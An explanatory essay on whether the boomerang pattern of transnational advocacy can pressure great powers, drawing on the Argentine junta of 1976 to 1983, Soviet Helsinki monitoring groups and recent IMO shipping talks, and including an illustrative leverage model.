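# Whether the boomerang pattern of advocacy works against great powers

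## What the boomerang pattern is and what it needs

In the boomerang pattern, people whose own government will not listen to them find allies abroad, who then press that government from outside. The pattern is named for the way a demand leaves the country and comes back as pressure from abroad. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described it in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. It has become a standard account of how activists without an army or much money can change what states do.

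In most of the campaigns behind the model, the government under pressure was weaker than the governments applying it. Bassano (2014) points out in *The Boomerang Pattern* that the activists who started these campaigns came mostly from the Third World. It is much less clear that the pattern works against a great power, meaning a state so strong that no single outside state can coerce it without losses it would find unacceptable. The Soviet Union was a great power, and the United States and China are great powers now. These two are also the main developers of frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time), so the answer matters in practice to anyone who hopes to restrain that technology from abroad.

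### How the pressure travels

Keck and Sikkink's diagram begins with a government, State A, that blocks its own citizens, for example when courts turn away their petitions or newspapers will not print their complaints. The citizens send what they know to a transnational advocacy network, made up of activists, organisations and officials in several countries who share values and exchange information on one cause. Network members then go to their own governments, where they have votes and access, or to an international body, and these press State A.

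After raising the alarm, the people inside State A (the domestic link) keep supplying evidence and use the outside pressure in their arguments at home. Their foreign partners need them too, because a group in Washington or London with no partners in the country has a weak claim to be fighting alongside the victims rather than only on their behalf.

The requirement that State A first block its citizens is less settled than the diagram suggests. *Political Openness and Transnational Activism* (2006), an article on the conditions under which activists go abroad, describes closed channels at home as one of the most widely accepted preconditions in the field, then questions whether they are necessary. This matters for a democracy like the United States, where citizens can nearly always sue or lobby but may still lose every time.

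### Tactics and leverage

Keck and Sikkink describe four tactics that networks use. Information politics means quickly getting credible, usable facts to the people who can act on them. Symbolic politics means using an event, image or story to help a faraway audience understand a situation. Accountability politics means holding a government to its promises, as Soviet dissidents did with the Helsinki Accords of 1975.

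The remaining tactic, leverage politics, matters most to the boomerang because it lets weak groups use the power of stronger ones. Material leverage ties the demand to money, trade, arms, technology or votes. For example, a loan may be approved only if prisoners are released. Moral leverage relies on a government's wish for a good reputation, and Keck and Sikkink use the old phrase "mobilization of shame" for it. Campaigns usually combine the two.

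### A worked case: Argentina, 1976 to 1983

On 24 March 1976 a military junta overthrew President Isabel Perón. Its security forces abducted people, tortured most of them and killed many, while the government refused to say where they were. By July the US embassy was passing on estimates in the thousands, according to the official history in the *Argentina Declassification Project*. Relatives filed habeas corpus petitions, the ordinary legal demand that a state account for a prisoner, but the executive blocked this route by declining to supply the information.

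At first the US government did not help either. Two days after the coup, Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, told his staff that the new government would need "a little encouragement from us". When the US ambassador complained in September that the junta had not disciplined anyone for abuses, its president, Jorge Videla, replied that Kissinger understood the problem.

Congress acted before the White House, passing the Harkin Amendment in 1976. It instructed the US representative at the Inter-American Development Bank to vote against loans to governments that grossly and consistently violated human rights, unless the money would directly help the needy. The State Department's *Telegram 227379 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Argentina* warned the ambassador that this exception could not cover an industrial loan due before the bank's board on 16 September. Amnesty International,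 the London-based human rights organisation, sent a mission to Argentina that November and published its findings the following March. Price (2003) notes in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of research on such campaigns, that "disappearances" had no name as a type of abuse until Amnesty treated them as one.

Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and cut the military aid planned for Argentina that year. In August Congress enacted the Kennedy-Humphrey Amendment, which banned all US military aid, training and arms sales to the country from 1 October 1978. The delay gave American officials more than a year to use the approaching ban in bargaining. Relations did not break down, though. Carter received Videla at the White House on 9 September 1977 and complimented him on his Spanish, according to the meeting record drafted by Chaplin (1977).

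By then the domestic link had access to the American government at the highest level. The State Department's *Human Rights Situation in Argentina* (1977) is the draft record of a meeting at the US embassy in Buenos Aires on 21 November. There, three leaders of the Permanent Assembly for Human Rights, an Argentine group, briefed Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and his assistant secretary for human rights, Patricia Derian. The Assembly supplied information, such as the list of 5,465 disappearances since 1975 that it published in May 1979. Vaky and Derian (1979), in *Current Human Rights Situation in Argentina*, told their superiors in Washington that an earlier list had contained 80 cases from 1978 that the embassy knew nothing about. No Argentine newspaper had agreed to print the May list, so the facts were reaching the American government more easily than the Argentine public.

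The bargaining was most exact in February 1978. The United States had decided to vote against two World Bank loans to Argentina, $109 million for grain silos and $9 million for a cement plant. Since 20 December the junta had released about 440 people detained under its state-of-siege powers, and in February it published the names of 1,500 such prisoners. In *U.S. Reaction in IFIs to Argentine Human Rights Actions*, Todman (1978) asked the deputy secretary of state whether to keep the two "no" votes or reward the junta by abstaining. The deputy secretary chose to abstain, against the advice of the human rights bureau. In the same memo, Todman reported that the embassy had heard of 39 new disappearances since the start of December, including two French nuns. The junta had secured the abstentions by admitting whom it held, while the abductions went on. The lists still had some value because,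 as Vance explained to Carter, a prisoner is less likely to come to harm once the government has acknowledged holding him.

The Export-Import Bank, the US government bank that finances purchases of American goods, provided more leverage. *Human Rights and Economic Policy Under the Argentine Military Dictatorship, 1976-1983* (Ross, 2018) reports that by August 1978 the bank had refused $683 million in loans for Argentina on human rights grounds. *Carter bloqueo a la dictadura mas de us 1000 m en creditos*, an El Cronista report on declassified American figures, puts the number of rejected applications at eleven. One of them, for $270 million, was for American equipment for the Yacyretá hydroelectric dam. The commander of the Argentine navy, Emilio Massera, wanted the dam and pushed Videla to get the loan back. On 5 September 1978, Videla met the US vice president, Walter Mondale, in Rome.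 They agreed that Videla would admit the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, whose visit he had been resisting, and that the Carter administration would restore the loan in return. The commission came a year later and reported "numerous and serious" violations.

Meanwhile the disappearances became rarer. Vaky and Derian give averages of about 300 a month in 1976, 180 in 1977 and 55 in 1978. When they wrote in August 1979, they had reports of seventeen disappearances in total since the start of February.

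The *Argentina Declassification Project* leaves open how much of this fall the pressure caused. In 1980 the US embassy thought that the military cared less about foreign sanctions than about finishing off the guerrillas, and that fewer people were disappearing because fewer guerrillas were left. But most American officials believed that the guerrillas had already lost by early 1977, and 180 people a month still disappeared that year. The people taken in 1979 had no confirmed connection with terrorism either, so the number of guerrillas left cannot have been the only thing setting the rate. Vaky and Derian thought that Videla and his army commander were keeping promises they had made to Washington. The timing also casts doubt on the sanctions as a cause, because the monthly average had dropped by 40 per cent in 1977, before the arms ban took effect and before the Export-Import Bank turned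 down the dam. Outside pressure very probably produced the prisoner lists, and it certainly produced the commission's visit, since the terms of that trade are on record, but how much it helped to end the disappearances is unknown.

The pressure also harmed American interests. Boeing lost the financing for a $196 million sale of aircraft, and the American Chamber of Commerce in Argentina voted unanimously against the decision on the dam. Despite its anticommunism, the junta refused to join Carter's grain embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Ross reports that 80.3 per cent of Argentina's grain exports went to the Soviet Union in 1981. The Reagan administration took office that year and promised to stop scolding the junta in public. The economy and their record of abuses had hurt the generals' standing, and losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982 finally discredited them.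 Argentines elected a civilian government in October 1983.

### Five stages of influence

A campaign like this one can partly succeed. Keck and Sikkink separate five stages at which a network can have influence, and a campaign may get through some of them and then stall. Progress at one stage can help with another, since a government that has begun to talk about human rights is easier to embarrass. But a state can go through most of the stages without treating anyone better.

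| Stage | What counts as reaching it | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agenda setting | Governments or international bodies take up the issue | Reached by 1977, after Amnesty's mission and report |
| 2. Changed positions | States and organisations alter what they say in public or commit themselves to | Reached: Carter made human rights a theme of US policy, and the junta made commitments to American officials |
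| 3. Changed procedures | Institutions adopt new rules or open themselves to scrutiny | Reached: US voting rules on loans, and the junta's consent to an inspection |
| 4. Changed policy | The target adopts a different policy | Partly reached: prisoner lists, some releases and exits into exile |
| 5. Changed behaviour | The target acts differently towards the people concerned | Disappearances fell steeply, but the cause is in dispute |

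### What makes a target movable

Keck and Sikkink argue that the target state must be vulnerable, meaning open to outside incentives or sanctions, or to embarrassment over the gap between its words and its deeds. Vulnerability requires both that leverage is available and that the target is sensitive to it. A campaign may fail if either is missing. For example, a threat to withhold loans is useless against a government that does not want them, and even a government desperate for loans faces no such pressure if nobody is prepared to refuse it.

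The junta met both requirements. Its economic plan depended on foreign capital, and by August 1976 a foreign ministry official was warning that Washington had begun to make support conditional on human rights. The junta also cared enough about its reputation to pay a Manhattan public relations firm more than a million dollars. Keck and Sikkink expect moral leverage to work best on governments that want to belong to a community of respectable states. The generals, who saw themselves as defenders of the West, plausibly wanted to belong.

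Susan Burgerman, whose study of human rights campaigns in civil wars Price reviews, says the pattern also needs leaders who control their armed forces and care about the country's standing abroad, as well as organised groups at home. She adds that a major power with overriding interests in the target can obstruct enforcement. Kissinger's conduct in 1976 and Reagan's in 1981 fit that description. Price finds the appeal to reputation incomplete because it doesn't explain how leaders come to care about reputation. He also sees some merit in the complaint that this literature neglects failures. This is a real weakness because, if scholars mostly pick campaigns that made some progress, the conditions they find may also be present in the failures, and it is even harder to infer from cases like Argentina when the pattern works against powerful states.

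In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink extended the boomerang into the spiral model, which treats change as the result of repeated rounds of pressure. A government moves from repression to denial, then to tactical concessions, acceptance of the norm in principle and finally compliance, though it can get stuck along the way. The junta was roughly at the stage of tactical concessions in 1978, when it traded prisoner lists for abstentions.

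Washington could hold up Argentina's dam and face only some angry exporters and a gap in a grain embargo. Which parts of the boomerang pattern still work when State A, the government under pressure, is a great power?

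## How a target's power changes the leverage against it

Argentina needed foreign money and could do little to retaliate against the governments that withheld it. A great power needs such money much less and is much better able to retaliate.

Material leverage requires an outsider to control something that the target needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. The US Export-Import Bank had such leverage in the case of the Yacyretá dam. No foreign bank has similar leverage over Washington, and much of the dependence is instead on the United States. Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, places the United States at the centre of the financial, technological and military networks that other countries use. Even NATO members wary of Washington are reluctant to buy their weapons elsewhere, and after two decades of growing American financial coercion, the world has barely begun to move away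 from the dollar.

This dependence gives a great power counter-leverage, the power to punish or reward the states that might press it. A government that controls the hub of a network can watch what passes through it and threaten to cut others off. Drezner points out that shutting one country out of a payment system leaves the threat to the next one intact, whereas troops sent to one country are unavailable for another. He also finds that Washington has recently had most success when it used this power on its long-standing allies, the governments American activists would most naturally ask for help. China's counter-leverage comes from trade and aid. Countries that rely on Chinese goods have become less likely to criticise Beijing's human rights record or to meet the Dalai Lama.

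The risk of punishment also creates a free-rider problem among critics. If the target gives way, every state that wanted the change benefits, but the target retaliates only against those that spoke up, so each state would rather another took the risk. The problem also exists with weak targets, but it matters less there because one determined government may be enough to change their behavior.

### Votes and vetoes

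When the World Bank considered loans to Argentina, the United States could offer its vote in exchange for concessions. Great powers more often cast such votes than are subject to them. The United States and China, as permanent members of the UN Security Council, can veto its resolutions, as the Soviet Union could. Outside the Council, they need partners to block action against them.

Powerful states can sometimes block international rules, as a dispute over shipping shows. In 2025 countries in the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, agreed on a "net-zero framework" that would put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Later that year a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its formal launch, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Zaritsky and Patrick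 (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, treat the American campaign as a test of whether multilateral bodies can defy the United States.

The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) Net-Zero Framework came through talks in September 2026 largely intact, although the United States and several oil producers had pushed to weaken it, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). But in December, IMO members approved a weaker text. They also put off adoption for a second time, even though most countries backed the core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The United States has no veto, so it needed partners to get the delay and the weaker text. The oil producers among them had their own reasons to object, so American power probably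 doesn't explain the whole result.

### An illustrative decision model

A small model shows how these effects combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. It has two rules:

- The target concedes if the expected cost of the pressure exceeds the cost of conceding: n × p × L > C. Here n is the number of states pressing, L is the loss each can threaten, p is the chance that each carries out its threat, and C is the cost of conceding.
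- An outside state presses only if what it expects to gain exceeds the retaliation it expects: G > r × R. Here G is the gain, R is the damage that retaliation would do, and r is the chance of it.

| | Aid-dependent state | Great power |
|---|---|---|
| Loss one outside state can threaten (L) | 100 | 10 |
| Chance it carries out the threat (p) | 60% | 60% |
| Expected cost to the target, per state pressing | 60 | 6 |
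| Cost of conceding (C) | 40 | 40 |
| States needed to move the target | 1 | 7 |
| Outside state's gain (G) | 5 | 5 |
| Damage from retaliation (R) | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of retaliation (r) | 20% | 50% |
| Expected retaliation | 2 | 15 |
| Result | One donor presses and the target concedes | Nobody presses |

A single donor is enough to move the aid-dependent state. The donor presses because it expects to gain 5 and lose 2, and the target gives up 40 to avoid an expected loss of 60. Moving the great power would take seven states pressing at once, since each adds 6 to the pressure and only the seventh brings the total, 42, above 40. No state starts, because each expects to lose 15 for a gain of 5, and even that overstates the gain, since a state that pressed alone would fail. The outside states' condition therefore fails and the target's is never reached, even though seven states together could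 move the great power in this example.

A coalition might solve the problem if its members could share the risk of punishment. Suppose the target can retaliate against only one of the seven. Each member then expects to lose 15 ÷ 7, or about 2.1, and pressing is worth it again. But if the target can cut off seven countries almost as easily as one, each member still risks the full loss of 15. This is why Drezner's point that threats don't run out weakens the case for coalitions.

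Free-riding can still keep a coalition from forming, even if its members would share the punishment. Suppose that 4 of the 5 units of gain come from the change itself, which every state enjoys, and only 1 is credit with voters for having pressed. A state that expects seven others to press anyway would gain 1 by joining them and risk a share of the punishment equal to 15 ÷ 8, or about 1.9, so it stays out. If enough states reason like this, the coalition never forms.

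The model wrongly treats each government as a single calculating person, and it leaves out people whom retaliation hardly reaches, such as judges or scientists. But it does explain why the rarity of sanctions against great powers is poor evidence about whether sanctions would work. It also suggests an easier approach, which is to make conceding less damaging, for example by letting a leader present the change as his own idea.

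### The 2013 scope conditions

The spiral model dealt with authoritarian governments in states such as Kenya, Guatemala and the Philippines. *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, 2013) extended it to great powers, both democratic and authoritarian, and to companies and guerrilla groups. The omission of great powers had become hard to ignore after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The book's closing chapter, *Conclusions* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, 2013), lists torture, secret prisons, kidnapping and targeted killing among the violations that followed, and attributes them to "the greatest global power".

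The revised theory concerns how a government moves from commitment, accepting a norm as binding, to compliance, following it in practice. Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, describe five scope conditions, the circumstances in which a given kind of outside pressure can produce that move.

The kind of pressure that works depends partly on whether the target is a democracy. Courts and public shaming should work better on democracies, where respect for rights is part of how the system justifies itself. Sanctions and rewards may backfire there because people take them as an insult. The reverse may be true of autocracies. Success also depends on whether the state can enforce its own decisions, and whether the people who make the commitment control the conduct in question. A government can stop its army from torturing prisoners more easily than it can stop local police forces. This can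 make a powerful state easier to change in some respects. For example, the Bush administration's use of waterboarding came from the top, so a decision at the top could end it.

The two remaining conditions are forms of vulnerability. Material vulnerability is exposure to economic or military pressure, and here Risse and Börzel expect great powers to resist campaigns more easily than small states. They doubt that sanctions alone would move the Chinese or Russian government, even if the whole international community imposed them. This is a more pessimistic view than the invented numbers above imply.

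Social vulnerability is the wish to be accepted by a group that cares about the norm, and even a materially strong target can have it. The oil company Shell was rich and powerful, but it lost serious revenue when activists organised consumer boycotts over rights violations in Nigeria. Shaming succeeds only if the target, or an audience that matters to it, believes in the norm. Some governments are influential enough to weaken that belief. Several Asian governments did so by arguing that human rights were a Western idea at odds with "Asian values". After 2001 the Bush administration did so for a time by claiming that the ban on torture had exceptions.

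Together, the conditions suggest different approaches to today's two great powers. Against the United States, shame and lawsuits look more promising than sanctions. China is harder to influence because incentives are the natural tool for its political system, but its wealth weakens them. China's material and social vulnerability were both falling, according to the book's chapter on the country, *Resisting the power of human rights* (2013).

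Social vulnerability is also hard to measure before a government responds to pressure. Explaining a concession by the government's concern for its reputation is circular if the concession is the only evidence of that concern.

### The sceptical case

In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2008) argue that outside forces constrain the United States very little. Both disapproved of George W. Bush's foreign policy, and in 2003 they began a paper meant to show that a superpower acting alone would face strong constraints under every main theory of international relations except realism, which explains world politics by the distribution of power among states. They couldn't make the argument work, and in the book they explain why.

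Brooks and Wohlforth argue that other great powers are not about to form a coalition against the United States, that its growing exposure to the world economy has not made its security policy easier for others to influence, that it does not need a good general reputation for cooperation, and that it need not follow existing rules to keep the international order legitimate. Most scholars thought that constraints grew along with a state's power. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that those scholars took their theories from periods with two or more leading powers, and that the constraints generally stop working once one state is far enough ahead.

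Their answer on reputation matters most for advocates. Many scholars believed that if the United States broke its word on one subject, other governments would cooperate less on subjects it valued, such as trade. If that rarely happens, advocates cannot count on a broken promise about prisoners or weapons to harm American interests elsewhere, and they have to rely on the embarrassment alone to put pressure on Washington.

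Brooks and Wohlforth's argument is narrower than it may seem, however. They study security policy and look for constraints that operate throughout the international system. They leave out the kind of pressure a boomerang campaign applies, which comes from particular actors on a particular issue. They also set aside domestic politics, where people inside the target state use outside pressure. Their case rests on a degree of American dominance that they call unprecedented and that neither the Soviet Union nor China has had. China's rise since 2008 makes the book a less certain guide to the United States today.

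### Why a great power may still be exposed

The scholars whom Brooks and Wohlforth criticise start from the fact that great powers want to lead as well as win. Other governments follow more willingly if they think the leader has some right to its position, and a government that claims such a right invites others to judge its conduct. Great powers also make many public commitments, and advocates can use accountability politics to try to hold them to each one. Even China still professes a commitment to human rights at the United Nations, though it disputes much of what that commitment entails.

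Great powers also need things from other states. An overseas base requires the host's permission, and exporters need foreign customers. Drezner notes that American sanctions on Russia in 2022 mattered far more because European and Pacific allies also froze Russian assets. When Iran fired missiles at Israel in 2024, Britain, France and Jordan helped the United States defend Israel.

Counter-leverage can also weaken over time. According to Drezner, the United States now uses economic coercion more often but does not succeed at a higher rate, and its allies are discussing how to depend on it less. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, publicly attacked the use of "tariffs as leverage". Russia has already lost leverage in this way. Before 2022, policymakers on all sides thought that its gas pipelines gave it leverage over Europe. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Europe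 accepted some economic hardship and turned to other suppliers, and Russia could not find buyers for all the gas.

This is stronger evidence that allies could make trouble for a great power than that they would do so for activists. Carney was objecting to the treatment of countries like his own. A government with some influence in Washington will usually use it on trade and defence first, leaving less for a campaign about another country's prisoners. The best opportunities are probably narrow ones, where the great power wants a specific thing from a specific state and the activists' demand is easy to grant by comparison.

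### How to tell leverage from a change the target wanted anyway

Governments sometimes drop policies they had already tired of, and campaigners then take the credit. Six observable signs help to distinguish these cases from ones where campaigning changed the policy, and the Argentine case illustrates most of them.

1. **Timing.** The change follows the pressure and clusters around votes or deadlines. Argentina's disappearances fail this test for the American arms ban, since they began to fall before it took effect.
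2. **Earlier resistance.** The target had been refusing and gives up something it valued. Videla's consent to the human rights commission's visit is an example.
3. **Fit.** The concession matches the demand and goes little further. The junta named its prisoners and went on abducting people.
4. **Variation.** Conduct improves where the target is exposed to pressure and stays the same where it isn't.
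5. **Private records.** Officials cite the pressure when they talk among themselves. Their public explanations are worth less, because a leader who gave way has a reason to deny it.
6. **Reversal.** The old conduct returns once the pressure lifts. If it doesn't return, that proves little, since the change may have become law or habit in the meantime.

Timing alone is weak evidence, because an election or a court ruling may have come in the same month. It is more useful to ask whether that event would have produced the same change at the same time on its own.

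American conduct at the IMO shows few of these signs. Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Laura DiBella, chairman of the US Federal Maritime Commission, said the shipping framework "will never be enforced" but that Washington backed further talks. Her terms included voluntary compliance, no carbon tax and no IMO fund. On those terms the United States would give up nothing it had defended, so its willingness to talk is weak evidence of leverage.

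Leverage against a great power can also exist without the usual signs. A government may quietly drop a plan because it expects an outcry, so there is no visible concession. Or it may show that criticism hurts by trying to suppress it, as China did in 2010 when it threatened governments to keep their diplomats away from the Nobel ceremony for the imprisoned activist Liu Xiaobo. Private records are the best way to find such cases. Most of the relevant American and Chinese records are still closed, but historians can now read a good deal of what Soviet leaders told each other.

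## How activists held the Soviet Union to the Helsinki Final Act

The best-documented boomerang campaign against a great power relied on the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement the Soviet Union itself had wanted. The Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and 32 other European countries signed the act, also called the Helsinki Accords, on 1 August 1975. Within a year, a small group of Soviet citizens was using it to ask foreign governments for help against their own. For most of the next decade, the Soviet authorities responded by jailing them. In 1986 the authorities began to free prisoners and let more people leave the country, though historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to these changes.

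### What Moscow wanted and what it signed

Soviet leaders had been asking for a European security conference since the 1960s. They wanted other states to accept the borders left by the Second World War and, with them, Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Western European governments accepted the idea on condition that the agenda also covered human rights and contacts between ordinary people, according to Badalassi and Snyder, in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*. (The CSCE was the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which negotiated the Final Act and later reviewed it.)

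The negotiators sorted their subjects into three "baskets". The first contained ten principles for relations between states, all with equal standing, including the inviolability of frontiers, non-intervention in internal affairs and respect for human rights. The second dealt with trade and science. The third covered practical matters that the Soviet state tightly controlled, such as reuniting divided families, marrying a foreigner and reading foreign newspapers.

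Soviet leaders had several reasons to think these promises harmless. The Final Act is not a legally binding treaty (Centre for European Reform, *The Helsinki Final Act at 50*, 2025), and it provided for no court or penalties. Soviet negotiators also expected the principles on sovereignty to make the human rights clauses unenforceable (Finch, *A Dialogue on Human Rights*, 2012). The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, believed he had an understanding with Washington about non-interference, according to the National Security Archive (2006), an American research institute that publishes declassified records. Kissinger had given Moscow reason to believe this by telling the Soviet foreign minister that the Americans were staying out of the third basket. He also joked that the Soviets could write its provisions "in Swahili" for all the difference they would make (Pap, *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists,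 and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*, 2025).

Many Americans agreed that Moscow had won. Snyder's *Jerry, Don't Go* describes opposition from members of Congress and Americans of East European descent, who thought President Gerald Ford had conceded too much. Some East European diplomats were more perceptive. According to Preston's *Heresy from Lesser Voices*, they warned their Soviet colleagues about the third basket, but Moscow wanted the settlement too badly to listen.

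### How Soviet citizens reached foreign governments

The Soviet government was so pleased with the Helsinki Final Act that it printed the full text in the newspapers. Earlier human rights agreements had appeared only in small specialist editions, so many readers learnt for the first time that their government had made such promises. Ludmilla Alexeyeva recalls in *The Human Rights Movement During Detente* (1985) that people soon began to cite the Final Act when officials refused them something they badly needed.

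The physicist Yuri Orlov saw a larger use for the Final Act. He had lost one job in 1956 after criticising the authorities and another after writing to Brezhnev in 1973. Other dissidents' letters to the leadership had also failed. Alexeyeva, who founded the Moscow Helsinki Group with him, says he concluded that Soviet leaders would listen to their own citizens only if intermediaries abroad persuaded them to. In a memoir that Finch quotes, she wrote that the group would "use the governments of the West to force our own government into dialogue". Keck and Sikkink named this strategy the boomerang pattern two decades later.

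The Final Act suited this plan better than earlier agreements did. It treated human rights as a condition of peace, which gave other governments a reason to regard Soviet prisoners as their business. It also invited citizens to help their governments carry it out.

Orlov announced the group on 12 May 1976 at a press conference called by Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident. Its eleven founders collected complaints and wrote dry, precise reports, each about a particular breach of the Final Act. According to Reddaway's article *Russians still block mail, telephones* (August 1976), they sent their findings to the Moscow embassies of the states that had signed. They also gave them to foreign correspondents, and Western radio stations broadcast the news back into the Soviet Union. People in the provinces heard of the group this way, and some travelled long distances to find it. One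 was Ivan Kareysha, a farm worker expelled from his collective farm for complaining about local officials. Activists in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia formed their own groups. By 1978 the groups together had more than 50 members, according to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Reports of Helsinki Accord Monitors in the Soviet Union* (1978).

The KGB, the Soviet security service, understood the method. It told the leadership in a memorandum, later published by the National Security Archive, that the group was counting on Western public opinion and was not seeking support among the Soviet people.

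Soviet dissidents helped bring about the commission that published the 1978 reports. In August 1975 Millicent Fenwick, a first-term congresswoman from New Jersey, visited Moscow and asked to meet real Russians. A *New York Times* correspondent took her to a flat where Orlov was waiting with a list of fifteen demands. She raised individual cases with Brezhnev, who later called her "obsessed". After returning home, she proposed a commission to monitor compliance. Kissinger opposed it as an intrusion into the president's control of foreign policy, but Ford signed the bill on 3 June 1976. The commission had six senators, six representatives and three executive-branch officials. As with Argentina, the activists won support in Congress before they won it from the White House.

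### Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna

The Final Act provided for follow-up meetings where the signatories would discuss how well they were keeping their promises. The first opened in Belgrade in October 1977. The American delegation used material from the Helsinki groups to accuse the Soviet Union of violating the human rights provisions. According to Alexeyeva, this was the first time governments had made such an accusation against Moscow at an official international meeting. But the European governments could not agree to support the Americans, and the meeting ended in 1978 with no relief for the groups.

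Arthur Goldberg, who had led the American delegation, wanted a private organisation in the United States to do similar work to the Moscow group's. According to Snyder's *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (2009), he helped secure a Ford Foundation grant of $400,000 over two years. The result was Helsinki Watch, which later grew into Human Rights Watch. Robert Bernstein, the president of Random House, chaired it, and Jeri Laber directed it. In September 1979 Laber met the Moscow group in Sakharov's flat and took photographs, which *Life* magazine published. Publishing them was symbolic politics in Keck and Sikkink's sense, because it gave a distant public particular people to care about.

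Helsinki Watch then stationed a representative at the Madrid meeting, which ran from 1980 to 1983, and kept a representative there after most journalists had left. Laber briefed fourteen ambassadors from NATO and neutral countries over lunch and was surprised that much of what she told them was new to them. The head of the American delegation, Max Kampelman, thought West European diplomats were cautious because nobody at home was pressing them. In 1982 Helsinki Watch helped found the International Helsinki Federation, which linked national committees in eight Western and neutral countries. Aryeh Neier, the vice chair of Helsinki Watch, wanted the federation partly because he feared that Moscow would dismiss a purely American group as an arm of the Reagan administration.

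Private organisations could attend some of the official discussions at Vienna from 1986 to 1989, but they still needed governments to make their case. Andrei Zagorski, whose research Pap summarises, finds that they never gained direct access to the negotiations.

### The Jackson-Vanik amendment and emigration

The Final Act had no penalties, but the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the US Trade Act of 1974 denied normal tariffs and government-backed credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of refuseniks, Soviet Jews whom the authorities had refused permission to leave. Presidents Nixon and Ford opposed the amendment because they thought it would damage relations with Moscow. Finch reports that the dissident movement widely supported it.

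Emigration is the easiest result to count. American Jewish organisations tracked departures, and their figures, rounded here, show large swings.

| Year | Jews leaving the Soviet Union | Relations with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 35,000 | Détente; Congress is debating the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,000 | The amendment is law; Moscow has rejected a trade agreement because of it |
| 1979 | 51,000 | The two governments sign the SALT II arms treaty |
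| 1984 | 900 | Hostile, after the invasion of Afghanistan and American sanctions |
| 1987 | 8,000 | The two governments sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| 1989 | 71,000 | The Cold War is ending |

The amendment was in force both when 51,000 people left in a year and when only 900 did, so it cannot explain the swings by itself. Emigration fell after Congress passed it. The numbers rose when Moscow could expect a treaty or better trade, and collapsed once Washington had imposed sanctions and had little left to offer. This pattern is consistent with Soviet leaders using exit permits as a bargaining chip, but also with the simpler explanation that everything became easier when relations were good. After 1985 the country was also changing from within, which makes the last two figures harder to credit to American pressure.

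### Years of repression, 1977 to 1985

At first the Final Act gave the activists some protection. The National Security Archive finds that arrests were unusually low in 1975 and 1976 because the KGB did not want to harm détente or embarrass the Communist parties of Western Europe. But in December 1975 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, reported to the leadership that the state would have to go on jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought, according to the summary in the Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016). He also reported that the country had 860 political prisoners and that his officers had warned 63,108 people between 1971 and 1974.

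The arrests began in February 1977, nine months after the Moscow group started work. Orlov was among the first arrested, and Anatoly Shcharansky, a refusenik and fellow founder, followed in March. A court later sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. By the end of 1978 the authorities had arrested fifteen members of the five groups.

President Jimmy Carter's open support for the dissidents did not start the crackdown, though it may have affected how harshly the authorities behaved afterwards. Soviet records show that the KGB sent the party leadership a memorandum on stopping the group on 5 January 1977, and that the Central Committee's secretariat approved measures against Orlov and three others on 20 January, the day Carter took office. The State Department's statement in praise of Sakharov came a week later, and Carter's letter to him arrived only after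 Orlov's arrest. These dates cast doubt on the view of some people in the West that Carter had put the dissidents in danger by supporting them openly, and on the view of many in Moscow that he had not been firm enough.

Alexeyeva thought that the government had to choose between losing prestige in the West and losing control at home, and that it "preferred to sacrifice its prestige". In the terms of the earlier model, it had more to lose by conceding than by refusing. A one-party state could free a single prisoner at little risk, but tolerating a permanent group of independent critics was much more dangerous. As détente faded, the government also had less to lose by arresting them.

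Arrests and sentences rose again from 1979 and peaked in 1983. The authorities sent Sakharov into internal exile in January 1980. The remaining members of the Moscow group disbanded it on 6 September 1982, when the authorities were preparing charges against one of them, 75-year-old Sofia Kalistratova. In 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviet state had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. Neier later said that people at Helsinki Watch were generally pessimistic about ever having much impact on the Soviet bloc.

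Pressure helped some people even in these years. In December 1976 Moscow exchanged the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky for a Chilean Communist leader. A small commission linked to the Moscow group investigated the use of psychiatric hospitals to hold dissidents and secured several releases. In 1977 an international congress of psychiatrists condemned the Soviet practice based on the commission's evidence. Douglas Selvage, who has studied the files of the KGB and the East German secret police, argues that their governments' need for Western money and arms agreements also limited what the two agencies could do. They crushed the groups at home but could not break up the network abroad. Pap reports that Selvage calls this "transformation by linkage".

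### Concessions from 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 but did not immediately free the political prisoners in the camps. In September 1986 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered an American list of 25 dissidents. Gorbachev agreed to free only Orlov, according to the National Security Archive's *Remembering Professor Yuri Orlov* (2020). The release was part of a deal that settled a spy scandal and cleared the way for Gorbachev's summit with Reagan at Reykjavik. Anatoly Marchenko, another founder of the Moscow group, died in prison that December after a hunger strike for the release of political prisoners. Within days, Gorbachev allowed Sakharov to return to Moscow.

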